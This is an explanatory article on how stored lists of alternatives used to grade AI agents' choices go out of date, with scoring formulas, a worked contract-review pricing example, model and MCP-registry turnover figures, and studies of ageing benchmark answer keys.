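# How reference option sets for grading AI agents go out of date

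## What a reference option set is and how graders use it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, calling other software or placing an order. Many of these tasks involve a choice, such as which supplier to use or which flight to book. A reference option set is a stored list of the alternatives the agent had when it made such a choice, with facts about each one. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, scores the agent's decision by comparing it with this list. Developers use these scores to compare agents, and some use them as the reward in training. The list describes the world as it was when someone compiled it. Products, prices and rules change afterwards, so the grader may compare the agent's choice with alternatives that differ from the ones the agent had.

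### Why graders judge the decision and not the outcome

Decision analysts, who study how people and organisations should choose under uncertainty, mostly reject grading a decision by how it turns out. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, give the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives without an accident, which does not make driving a good decision. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) describes judging decisions by their results as a cognitive bias, called outcome bias, and notes that poker players disparagingly call it "resulting". A poker play that wins 51% of the time can be the right play even though it loses almost half the time.

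Judging a decision ex ante means asking whether it was a good one given what the agent could have known and done on the decision date. Outcomes carry some information about this. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a methodological study with an application to language models, Helzner (2026) accepts them as a measure of decision quality under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Luck also tends to even out over thousands of poker hands, but when an agent picks one supplier for the coming year, the grader sees only one outcome.

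A grader who can't judge a decision by its outcome needs another standard. Helzner describes two candidates, one external and one internal. The external standard is a key that records which alternative an informed judge would select in each decision problem. The internal standard is whether the agent's choices fit together as a theory of rational choice requires. Keys take a lot of work to build. Helzner had no ready-made key for an experiment on sorting insurance claims, and building one would have meant asking specialists what they would choose, with results that depended on which specialists were asked. Helzner therefore develops the internal test.

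An agent can pass that test by ranking the options in front of it with perfect consistency, yet never have come across the best one. To notice this, a grader needs an outside record of what was available, which a reference option set provides. The set is easier to build than a full answer key because nobody has to mark the best option. It lists facts about the alternatives, and the grader uses those facts and the task's stated goal to work out which is best. People may still disagree about the goal, but they can look up which services were on sale on a given day and at what price.

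### Alternatives as one part of decision quality

In decision analysis, the standard account of a good decision has six requirements (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016, *Decision Quality*): an appropriate frame (what is to be decided), creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and tradeoffs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. Alternatives, information and values are what the decision maker can do, knows and wants, and together they form what the book calls the decision basis. Reasoning cannot make up for something missing from that basis. In a later article, Spetzler and colleagues compare the six requirements to a chain that is as strong as its weakest link, and add that a decision can be no better than the best alternative considered.

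Their main case concerns an oil company in Alberta. Its engineers had spent years on a way of extracting heavy oil from deep underground, and they kept proposing a single plan, which was to use the new method on a remote site and build a refinery there. Management kept refusing. When the company's leaders insisted on a full set of alternatives, the analysis favoured one that the engineers had not been promoting, which was to extract the oil with the new method and pay other firms to refine it. The authors developed the decision process that the company used and do not name the company, so the case illustrates their point but is weak evidence for it. The reasoning holds without the case, because analysing a single plan, however carefully, cannot turn up an option that is not in it.

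The framework is for people who draw up alternatives as part of making a decision. The grader of an AI agent keeps a second list, compiled separately, and checks the agent's work against it. Most of the framework's advice on what makes a good list still applies. The alternatives should differ in ways that matter. They should be serious contenders and not "decoys", inferior options added to make another look good. They should also be feasible. As Spetzler and colleagues put it, "If it isn't feasible, it doesn't belong on the list." Their advice to keep the number manageable applies less well, because it is based on how much a management team can analyse. A program can compare hundreds of entries, although someone has to keep all of them correct.

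### What an entry holds

Each entry needs a name, the attributes that affect the choice (mainly price, but also speed, capacity or quality), the conditions under which the agent can choose the option, the source of these facts, and a date. The list date is the latest date on which every entry was accurate.

*Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from the AI company Anthropic, shows how much detail a usable entry can need. It prices Anthropic's Claude language models per million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter use, and has an effective date of 31 August 2026. Standard processing for Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. US-only processing costs 10% more, and batch processing costs half the standard price. The card lists US-only processing for Opus 5 but not for the older Opus 4.5 when customers buy through Anthropic's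 own interface. An entry that read "Claude Opus 5, $5/$25" would be true but would omit conditions that could determine a particular buyer's choice. The card also excludes promotional prices, so even a correct copy may not show what a customer would pay.

### Coverage, regret and validity

Graders can put such a list to three uses, and each asks something different of the entries.

Coverage measures how widely the agent searched. The grader reads the agent's working notes or action log and counts how many of the listed alternatives the agent considered. If the list holds five suppliers and the agent looked into three, coverage is 3/5. The list needs little more than correct names for this use, but an agent can get full coverage by mentioning all five suppliers without examining any of them. Full coverage can also be more than a decision requires. Spetzler and colleagues count a requirement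 as fully met once further effort would not be worthwhile, and by that standard an agent that compares two suppliers before buying a box of paper has done enough. A sensible grader sets the expected coverage according to the stakes.

The second use is comparison with the best entry. Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen:

regret = V(best available option) − V(chosen option)

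When the options differ only in cost, regret is the cost of the chosen option minus the lowest cost on offer. An agent that picks a supplier at $120 a month when another would do the same job for $100 has a regret of $20. Decision theorists also use "regret" for a shortfall measured after the uncertainty has resolved, but in ex ante grading, V is the value one could have expected on the decision date. A key with a single right answer marks all but one of the tied best options wrong, whereas under regret they all score zero. This fits the standard theory of rational choice, which, as Helzner notes, permits any of the alternatives that share the highest expected utility.

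The formula refers to the best *available* option, but a grader has no direct access to everything that was available, so it uses the best *listed* option instead. Calculating regret reliably therefore requires correct attributes for the top entry and some assurance that the list isn't missing a better one.

Other entries can also matter when the grader converts regret into a mark. One method divides regret by the gap between the best and worst entries and subtracts the result from 1. If the list holds suppliers at $100, $120 and $200, an agent that chose the $120 supplier gets 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. Without the $200 supplier, which no sensible buyer would choose, the same decision gets 1 − 20/20, or 0.

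The remaining use is to check whether the chosen option was real, on offer and permitted. The crudest check fails the agent if the option's name is not on the list. A better one compares the conditions in the entry with those of the task. For example, an agent that must keep client data in the United States fails if it picks Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's own interface. The product is real, but the rate card lists no US-only option for that model through that interface.

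### Combining the checks in a rubric

Many graders of open-ended work fold checks of this kind into a rubric, a set of weighted criteria that the grader goes through one by one. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, give the usual arithmetic. A language model acts as judge and gives each criterion a judgment of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how well the response meets it. The score is then:

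score = sum of (weight × judgment) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a judgment of 1 on one of them means the fault is present. Negative weights count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores exactly 1.

A rubric for the choice of supplier might give weight 2 to comparing at least three listed suppliers, 5 to choosing the cheapest suitable one, 3 to meeting the delivery conditions and −2 to misquoting a price. An agent that earns full marks on the comparison and the conditions, earns half marks for choosing the second-cheapest supplier, and misquotes a price would score (2 + 2.5 + 3 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.55. Without the misquote, it would score 0.75. An agent that met no criterion and misquoted a price would score −0.2. Negative totals occur in practice. Shao and colleagues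 report a score of −13.0 on a percentage scale for one open research agent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with penalties for harmful answers.

They grade long research reports and use the scores both to evaluate systems and to train one. The formula works equally well for grading choices, but the criteria come from a different source. A criterion such as "recommends supplier B, the cheapest at $100" contains a reference option set, even if nobody wrote the set down in a separate file. A rubric with such criteria can therefore go out of date in the same way as a list.

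### A running example

Suppose a company wants a first reading of its contracts, and on 5 October 2026 it asks an agent to choose how to get it done. The work takes 200 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens a month. The grader's list has a list date of 31 August and three entries: manual review by staff, a model the company runs in-house, and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after the list date but before the company's request. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, gives its price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5.

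| Option | On the list of 31 August? | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | $5 / $25 | $2,000 |
| In-house model | Yes | none | $2,400 (invented) |
| Manual review | Yes | none | $3,000 (invented) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | $4 / $20 | $1,600 |

Opus 5 costs $2,000 (200 × $5 plus 40 × $25), and Opus 5.5 costs $1,600 (200 × $4 plus 40 × $20). Both models and their prices are real. The rate card's prices for Opus 5 match those in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, and its prices for Opus 5.5 match those in a copy of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Pricing*.

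Everything else is invented, including the token volumes and the other two costs. The example also assumes that all four options in the table meet the company's quality floor, or minimum standard of review, and that no other model on the market does. Without that assumption the example would fail, because Claude Sonnet 5, at $2 and $10 on the same rate card, would do the work for $800. The company also pays standard prices, with no discount for batches or for reusing stored text.

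The example also simplifies by holding token volumes equal. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task and estimates that typical workloads cost about 40% less than on Opus 5. If Anthropic's own estimate held for contract review, the monthly bill would be closer to $1,200. The example uses $1,600 so that the whole difference comes from list prices, which anyone can check.

### Missing and obsolete entries

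On 5 October, Claude Opus 5.5 is a missing entry, meaning an option that was available when the agent decided but was not on the list. An obsolete entry is a listed option that was no longer available, permitted or correctly described by the decision date. The example has no obsolete entries, since Opus 5 was still on sale at the listed price. The entry for the in-house model would have become obsolete if the company had switched that model off in September, and the entry for Opus 5 would have become obsolete if Anthropic had changed its price.

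A list is stale when it has either fault because the world changed after the list date. Lists can also be wrong from the first day. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported one such case in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. A benchmark marked a workaround by Opus 4.5, which relied on a ticket upgrade, as an error because it did not match the expected solution. The workaround was a missing entry, but the omission was not due to the list's age, since a more recent copy of the same list would have omitted it too.

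## How options appear, disappear and change, and how fast

A list that was correct on its list date can go stale in five ways: a new option appears, a provider withdraws an option, an attribute such as the price changes, a rule changes who may use an option, or an event changes which option is best. New options leave the list incomplete, and the other changes mostly make existing entries obsolete. Each of the five happened on a known date in the market for AI models and tools during 2026.

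### Five kinds of change

OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Sol model on 17 November 2026, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a table of release and shutdown dates for the models OpenAI sells to software developers. Any list of language models dated before then lacks Sol. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a technology blog's guide to replacing older models, gives Sol's price on 1 December as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, Sol could do the contract work in the running example for $800 a month, half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, if it met the company's quality floor. Someone who checked each entry on the August list could miss Sol's absence, because every entry might still be correct.

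A rubric that names the right answer can also go out of date when a new option appears. When OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5, it recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. By 18 November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol on its model retirements page, and TecAdmin reports that the recommendation had changed to GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A criterion such as "moves the company from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5" would have gone out of date within six months, even though GPT-5's shutdown date did not change.

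Withdrawals usually come with more warning. OpenAI announced on 22 April 2026 that it would retire its o4-mini model, and shut it down on 23 October. Between those dates the model was "deprecated", meaning that OpenAI no longer recommended it for new work but customers could still call it, so the entry for o4-mini became obsolete in October. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

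A model's retirement date can also depend on where the customer buys access. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) gives 23 December 2026 as the date GPT-5.6 Sol leaves the ChatGPT app. In late November, endoflife.date listed no shutdown date for developers who call the same model from their own software.

An option's attributes can change while its name stays the same. In mid-November, TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reported that from 1 December Google would route requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models with different prices and behaviour. A grader that checks whether an option still exists by sending it a request would get a response and miss that the entry's price and description were out of date. The same check on a model that OpenAI has shut down returns an error.

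A list can also end up with wrong attributes when someone swaps an option for its recommended replacement. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Its recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5. If someone changed only the name, the entry would still list the old price.

Rules can make the same entry correct for one buyer and obsolete for another. OpenAI restricted fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a customer's own examples, in stages. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the option too. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs. An agent that recommended fine-tuning in August 2026 could have been right for a company that used its fine-tuned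 model every day and wrong for one that had last used it in March.

Government rules can have the same effect. The US Commerce Department announced a rule intended to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. Under such a rule, a cloud provider's entry could become obsolete for a Chinese buyer while staying correct for an American one. When a rule lifts a restriction, options that the compiler left out as forbidden become missing entries.

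Events are harder to record, since they can change which option is best while every product stays on sale. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said that Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before then. Cursor was still on sale with the same OpenAI models on the day of the announcement, but it had become a worse choice for a team that wanted those models and was about to commit to one tool for a year.

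Whether this counts as an obsolete entry depends on what the list stores. A ranking, or an estimate of Cursor's value over the coming year, would have become obsolete on 28 August. A list of only current prices and features would still have been correct, but a grader that ranked the options by those facts could have picked the wrong one as best.

The size of the effect varied between teams. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) described three options for Cursor users. They could connect their own OpenAI account, which would work for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's coding extension inside Cursor or switch to another company's models. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at around 5%, so for many users the ranking of tools probably did not change.

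OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned 12 November shutoff and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The deal covers the GPT-6 models, including those that OpenAI had been withholding. If a list keeper had added "no OpenAI models after 12 November" to the entry in August, the entry would have been wrong. Cursor had also been renamed Grok Build by then, so a grader that required exact name matches would have failed an agent for choosing Grok Build when the list still called it Cursor.

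### Measured turnover

No one seems to have published a measurement of how fast reference option sets go out of date. The available counts cover models on sale, software tools, web tasks and reference answers, which all differ from option sets in ways that affect the rate.

OpenAI's catalogue comes closest, because its entries are options that a buyer could choose. According to endoflife.date's table, developers could use 52 OpenAI models on 26 November 2025. A year later, OpenAI had shut down 23 of them (44%) and added 43 others. It had also shut down three of the new ones, including GPT-5.3 Chat, which was available from 3 March to 10 August. The table leaves out preview models, which can have much shorter notice periods, and does not track price changes, so it understates how often entries became obsolete. It also covers a single company in an unusually fast-changing market, and a list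 of office suppliers, for example, would probably go out of date more slowly.

For tools, most of the recent evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside software. Public registries list the programs that offer tools through it, which are called MCP servers. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 versions of the official registry from between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 over that period, and only 133 of the 19,099 servers that appeared at any point were absent from the final count. A list copied from the registry on 30 April would therefore have lacked more than 15,000 servers by 28 July, while at most 133 of its entries would have been removed from the registry.

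Bharti took a digital fingerprint of each server's entry and found that 11.9% of the entries present at the start of a 30-day period had changed by the end. The estimate is fairly steady, since three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The fingerprint covers every field, including the version number. Servers' short descriptions changed for only 3.3% of servers in 30 days.

A server can be listed in a registry and not work. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 1,869 projects with remotely usable servers on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, and tested the servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from several online marketplaces and found only 8,656 (49.1%) valid. The rest were abandoned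 projects, placeholders or otherwise unusable. These entries were counted only once, and some of the unusable ones may never have worked, so the figure doesn't show how many stopped working over time.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers and found that 41.6% of those confirmed in one scan were absent from the next. This is consistent with developers creating servers for a single session or software test and then deleting them. A product can remain on offer while individual copies of it come and go, so this figure would badly overstate how fast an option list ages. Liu and colleagues examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1% by the latest version. These changes cover each server's whole history, which may be long or short, so the figures don't give a monthly rate.

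Not every change makes an entry obsolete. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues this about skills, the stored instructions that agents reuse for recurring tasks. It names eight kinds of change that can break a skill, including moved web addresses, new login requirements and altered data formats, but holds that a change matters only when it violates a condition on which the skill relies. Its benchmark therefore includes harmless edits to test for false alarms. By the same reasoning, a new version number makes an entry in an option list obsolete only if the price, the conditions or another attribute that the grader uses has also changed. Bharti's 11.9% is therefore not a rate of obsolete entries. The true rate could be lower, because some changes are harmless, or higher, because the registry fingerprints do not track what a service costs.

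*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks for web agents, each with a recorded sequence of steps that completes it. Of these, 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. This figure probably exaggerates how fast the options themselves changed, because moving a button on a website can make a recording outdated even if everything on sale stays the same.

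Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, worked with 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark published in July 2026 in which agents look up facts on live websites. In 13 of the tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, for example global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Han doesn't say how many of the 13 were differences of definition rather than outdated answers. His breakdown is approximate, and he couldn't reach 16 of the sites from his network. He was running the tasks by the end of August, so any outdated answers either went out of date within weeks of publication or were already out of date when the benchmark came out.

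Both studies count tasks or answers. A task with one reference answer goes out of date when that answer changes, whereas a list of eight options can go out of date when any of the eight changes or a ninth appears.

### The chance that a list is still correct

A short calculation shows how quickly these chances add up. Suppose that an entry has change rate r, the expected number of changes per month. If changes strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance that the entry is unchanged after t months is exp(−rt). For a list of n such entries, the chance that all of them are unchanged is that figure multiplied by itself n times, or exp(−nrt). If relevant new options arrive at rate m, the chance that none has arrived is exp(−mt). Multiplying the two gives:

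P(list fully correct after time t) = exp(−(nr + m)t)

An entry that changes at rate r has a half-life of 0.693 ÷ r, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having changed. In a list of eight entries with half-lives of 12 months, each entry has an 84% chance of being unchanged after three months. The chance that the whole list is still correct is then 0.84 to the eighth power, or about 25%, even if no new option has appeared.

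| Time since the list date | No new options | One new option every six months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63% | 53% |
| 3 months | 25% | 15% |
| 6 months | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 0.4% | 0.05% |

A half-life of 12 months is plausible for AI models. Withdrawals from OpenAI's catalogue imply about 14 months, without counting price changes. The arrival rate is harder to set, because it should include only options that suit the task. OpenAI added six models between the running example's list date (31 August) and its decision date (5 October), but two of them generate images and could not read a contract. The example leaves out the other four only because of its assumption that no further model meets the quality floor.

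The formula treats all entries as equally likely to change. If their rates differ and the list keeper knows them, the sum of the individual rates can replace nr. Using an average rate is riskier. In Bharti's registry data, 1.47% of servers changed on a typical day. Compounded over 30 days, that rate would mean 35.8% had changed, three times the 11.9% that Bharti measured. The estimate is too high because the same servers keep changing. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters never changed. For a list of eight servers drawn at random, the chance that all eight are unchanged after 30 days is 3% using the compounded rate and 36% using the measured rate. A list keeper should therefore estimate r from the share of entries that have changed at least once, not from the total number of changes.

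An entry's rate of change also varies over its life. In one group of servers that Bharti could follow from week to week, the rate fell by about two-thirds as the servers aged. If the formula uses rates from established products, a list full of new ones will need more attention than it suggests.

The assumption of independence fails when one cause changes many entries together. OpenAI shut down 17 of the 23 models on two days, eight on 23 July and nine on 23 October. It shut down none between 17 February and 23 July. If the withdrawals had been independent and spread evenly over the year, the chance of a given gap of that length would have been far below one in a thousand. Arrivals and withdrawals are also linked. In the statement TechRadar quotes, OpenAI says it generally retires models two generations back once it has rolled out new ones.

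In the extreme case, a single new law changes every entry at once. Suppose that all eight entries in the example still have a half-life of 12 months, but that only such a law can change them. The chance that the list is fully correct after three months rises from 25% to 84%, because it now depends on one possible change instead of eight independent ones. The expected number of wrong entries is about 1.3 in both cases, but independent changes usually produce one or two errors, while the shared law produces either none or eight.

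Laws and announced shutdowns also tend to have known dates, so a constant rate is the wrong model for them. For example, o4-mini was still available on 22 October, but its scheduled withdrawal was certain to make any list that included it wrong two days later.

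## How a stale list produces false penalties and false rewards

When the agent in the running example made its choice on 5 October 2026, the grader's list was five weeks old and lacked the cheapest option. How this affects the agent's score depends on what the agent chose and how the grader uses the list.

### Scoring the running example

Suppose the grader wants a score between 0 and 1 and takes a simple ratio:

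score = cost of the cheapest valid option ÷ cost of the chosen option

An option not on the list scores 0. The table compares the August list with a correct list for 5 October, which has Claude Opus 5.5 as a fourth entry.

| Agent's choice | Monthly cost | Score on the August list | Score on the correct list | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,600 | 0 | 1 | −1 (false penalty) |
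| Claude Opus 5 | $2,000 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 (false reward) |
| In-house model | $2,400 | 0.83 | 0.67 | +0.17 (false reward) |
| Manual review | $3,000 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.13 (false reward) |

The agent that made the best choice gets the worst score. The other three scores stay in the right order but are 25% too high, because the lowest cost on the August list is 25% above the lowest cost available. If Anthropic's estimate of a 40% saving held for this work, the correct score for Opus 5 would be only 0.6, and its false reward would double to 0.4.

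The stale list also distorts coverage scores, though less severely. An agent that considered Opus 5.5, the in-house model and manual review gets 2/3 on the August list, because Opus 5.5 isn't on it and the agent didn't consider Opus 5. An agent that considered the three listed options gets 3/3. On the correct list, both would get 3/4. The August list therefore gives different scores to two equally wide searches, and the higher score goes to the one that missed Opus 5.5, the cheapest option.

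A validity check that looks only for the name fails Opus 5.5, as if the agent had made the product up. The check can also wrongly pass an agent. If the company had switched off its in-house model in September, an agent that chose that model would still score 0.83 for a plan the company could not carry out.

### Regret when the best option is missing or gone

Because the grader measures regret from the best listed option, its error is the gap between that option and the best available one:

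regret on the list = true regret − [V(best available option) − V(best listed option)]

If the best option is missing from the list, the bracket is positive and the grader understates regret. In the running example the bracket is $400. The grader calculates zero regret for an agent that chose Opus 5, although the agent could have saved the company $400 a month. It calculates a regret of $400 for the in-house model, when the true figure is $800. If an agent chose Opus 5.5 and the grader looked up its cost, the grader would calculate a regret of −$400. True regret can't be negative, so a negative figure means that the list lacks an option or has the wrong price for one.

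If the best listed option no longer exists, the bracket can be negative, in which case the grader overstates regret. Suppose Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 5 in September and had not released Opus 5.5. The in-house model would have been the best choice, but a grader using the August list would still record a regret of $400 for choosing it.

The errors can also cancel out. If Anthropic had replaced Opus 5 with a new model at the same price, the list would have included an obsolete model and omitted its replacement, but the regret figures for the in-house model and manual review would still have been correct.

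The bracket is the same for every agent that faced the decision, so it doesn't change the order of agents that chose valid listed options, but it matters when the grader applies a fixed limit. If the company tolerates up to $500 of regret a month, the in-house model passes on the August list and fails on the correct one. Missing options also distort averages of the ratio score over many tasks. They inflate the other scores by a different factor on each task, so the tasks with the most valuable missing options get extra weight.

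### When two agents swap places

Let T be the average score an agent would get with correct lists, P its average false penalty and R its average false reward. Its score on the stale lists is then T − P + R, and P − R is its net loss. Suppose agent A is better than agent B, so that A has the higher T. B nevertheless comes out ahead when

(P − R for A) − (P − R for B) > (T for A) − (T for B)

Stale lists put B ahead of A when A's net loss in score exceeds B's by more than A's true lead. If both agents lose the same amount, their order doesn't change, however large the loss.

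A few stale lists can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a test has 100 decisions, ten of the lists lack the best option, and the costs are the same as in the running example. Agent A picks the new option in eight of the ten and B in two, and otherwise both pick the best listed option. On those ten decisions, each new option picked lowers the agent's score by a full point, and each old one raises it by 0.2. A therefore loses 7.6 points (8 − 2 × 0.2) and B loses 0.4 (2 − 8 × 0.2), so B finishes ahead if A's true lead is less than 7.2 points out of 100.

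Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, documents a swap of this kind in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by making changes to a database. The cause was a software fault, not an outdated reference list. Chen's scoring program read the database after the benchmark's reward function had overwritten it with the reference solution, so many failures counted as passes. Correct scoring of the same 4,320 runs cut the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points and Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5, which turned a 0.3-point lead for DeepSeek into an 8.8-point lead for Qwen. DeepSeek's apparent lead was too small to mean much, so the main damage was that the faulty scores hid Qwen's advantage.

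Errors in an answer key often barely change how models rank. An appendix to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for code efficiency, reviews several cases. Correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two large image collections for testing classifiers, did not change the ranking of models on the full test sets. Better tests for the coding benchmark HumanEval cut scores by as much as 28.9%, but only models that were nearly tied swapped places. Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in the benchmark ImageNet-Hard had no correct label. But when the models were rescored against the classes people had found in each picture, none of the top ten moved more than two places.

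*RePOPE* (2025) found a larger change in model rankings after relabelling a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in an image. Some of the models with the best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, dropped to the bottom.

None of these errors came from lists going out of date. Stale lists may well distort rankings more than ordinary labelling mistakes do, because they wrongly penalise agents that find new options, and some agents search better than others. Agents' scores are therefore unlikely to fall by the same amount, though nobody seems to have measured this.

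Teams that keep only the hardest tasks may make the problem worse. In ImageNet's validation set, 11.1% of labels are wrong, but Guo found that the share rises to 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. A test made up of decisions that every agent fails would probably also have a higher share of stale lists.

### Evidence from ageing answer keys

The closest evidence on ageing itself comes from factual question answering, where each question has one stored answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied five benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023 (TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware) and eight language models released between July 2023 and September 2024. It used a language model to identify time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. For example, SelfAware's stored answer for the country with the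 most people is China, but the answer is now India. Time-sensitive questions made up 2% of TriviaQA and 20% of TruthfulQA, with the other benchmarks in between.

The researchers then searched Wikipedia and the wider web on 18 and 19 July 2025 and had language models extract a current answer to each question. Another automated check decided whether two answers stated the same fact, so the researchers could compare each model's answer with both the stored answer and the current one. They defined three measures, each of which has a counterpart for option lists.

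| Measure | Definition for time-sensitive questions | Counterpart for option lists |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Drift Score | Share of questions whose stored answer differs from the current one | Share of decisions for which the best listed option differs from the best option on a correct list |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | Share of questions on which the model gives the current answer but fails against the stored one | Share of decisions on which the agent's choice passes on a correct list but fails on the stale one |
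| Temporal Alignment Gap | Accuracy against current answers minus accuracy against stored answers | Average score on correct lists minus average score on stale ones |

In the running example, the gap is +1 for an agent that chose Opus 5.5 and −0.2 for one that chose Opus 5. The gap is the same quantity as the net loss in the rank-swap condition.

The published drift scores range from 24.19% for Natural Questions to 63.78% for BoolQ. Across the benchmarks, the misleading rate ranged from 17.11% to 24.06% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and from 9.11% to 15.22% for Meta's older Llama-2-7B. The gap was positive in 70% of the 40 pairings of a model with a benchmark, meaning the model agreed more with current facts than with the stored answers. The remaining pairings all involved Llama models.

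The lowest and highest drift scores, for Natural Questions and BoolQ, are probably mistakes. The same two numbers appear in the paper's table of accuracy on current facts, as Qwen2.5-14B's results on those benchmarks. They are also inconsistent with GPT-4o-mini's results. On Natural Questions, 24.1% of its answers matched only the current answer and 11.0% matched only the stored one. The stored and current answers must differ in both cases, so at least 35% of the stored answers differed from the current ones, which is more than the reported drift. On BoolQ, 60.7% of its answers matched both, so at most 39% of the stored answers could have differed, which is less than the reported drift. The drift scores for the other three benchmarks, between 28% and 37%, are consistent with GPT-4o-mini's results to within about a point.

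Jiang and colleagues don't report false rewards, but they can be calculated from the paper's tables. Answers that match both keys add equally to both scores, so the gap between the scores equals the misleading rate (the rate of false penalties) minus the rate of false rewards. On BoolQ, Llama-2-7B had false penalties on 9.1% of the time-sensitive questions and false rewards on 16.9%, so its score on the old key was too high. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B had 11.2% of each. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a key is up to date, since this model scored 28.7% on both keys even though the old key marked more than a fifth of its answers incorrectly.

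Two models also changed places on BoolQ. Llama-3.1-8B beat Ministral-8B by 70.0% to 54.7% on the stored answers but lost by 57.6% to 59.6% on the current ones, a swing of 17.3 points. Ministral's 2.0-point lead is only nine questions out of about 450, so it would be safer to say that the old key turned a near-tie into a 15-point lead for Llama.

### Whether newer models lose more

Jiang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that newer models are more vulnerable to outdated benchmarks. They base it on the relatively high misleading rates of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. But GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B both came out in July 2024, and their average misleading rates across the five benchmarks were 21.3% and 11.0%. Among the Llama models, the average fell with every release, from 12.1% for Llama 2 to 9.7% for Llama 3.2, although the Llama 3.2 model was also smaller than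 the others.

Ability explains the pattern better than release date does. A model can receive a false penalty only when it gives the right answer, so more capable models, which give more right answers, lose more marks in total. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy on current facts in all five benchmarks. Dividing each model's average misleading rate by its average accuracy on current facts gives roughly the share of its right answers that the old keys would mark wrong. That share is 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 43% for Llama-2-7B, the oldest model in the study. The other six models fall between 33% and 44%, with no clear trend by date.

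The method may also have favoured the two models with high rates. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B both helped produce the current answers from the search results. If either filled a gap in the evidence from its own memory, the "current" answer would tend to match that model's own test answer.

The researchers had people check 105 retrieved answers, and 89.52% were accurate. A wrong retrieval can make a correct stored answer look outdated, which could add up to about ten points to a drift score. The score also counts stored answers that were already wrong when the benchmark came out. Most of the eight models were small, and they came out roughly two to three years before the ones in the running example.

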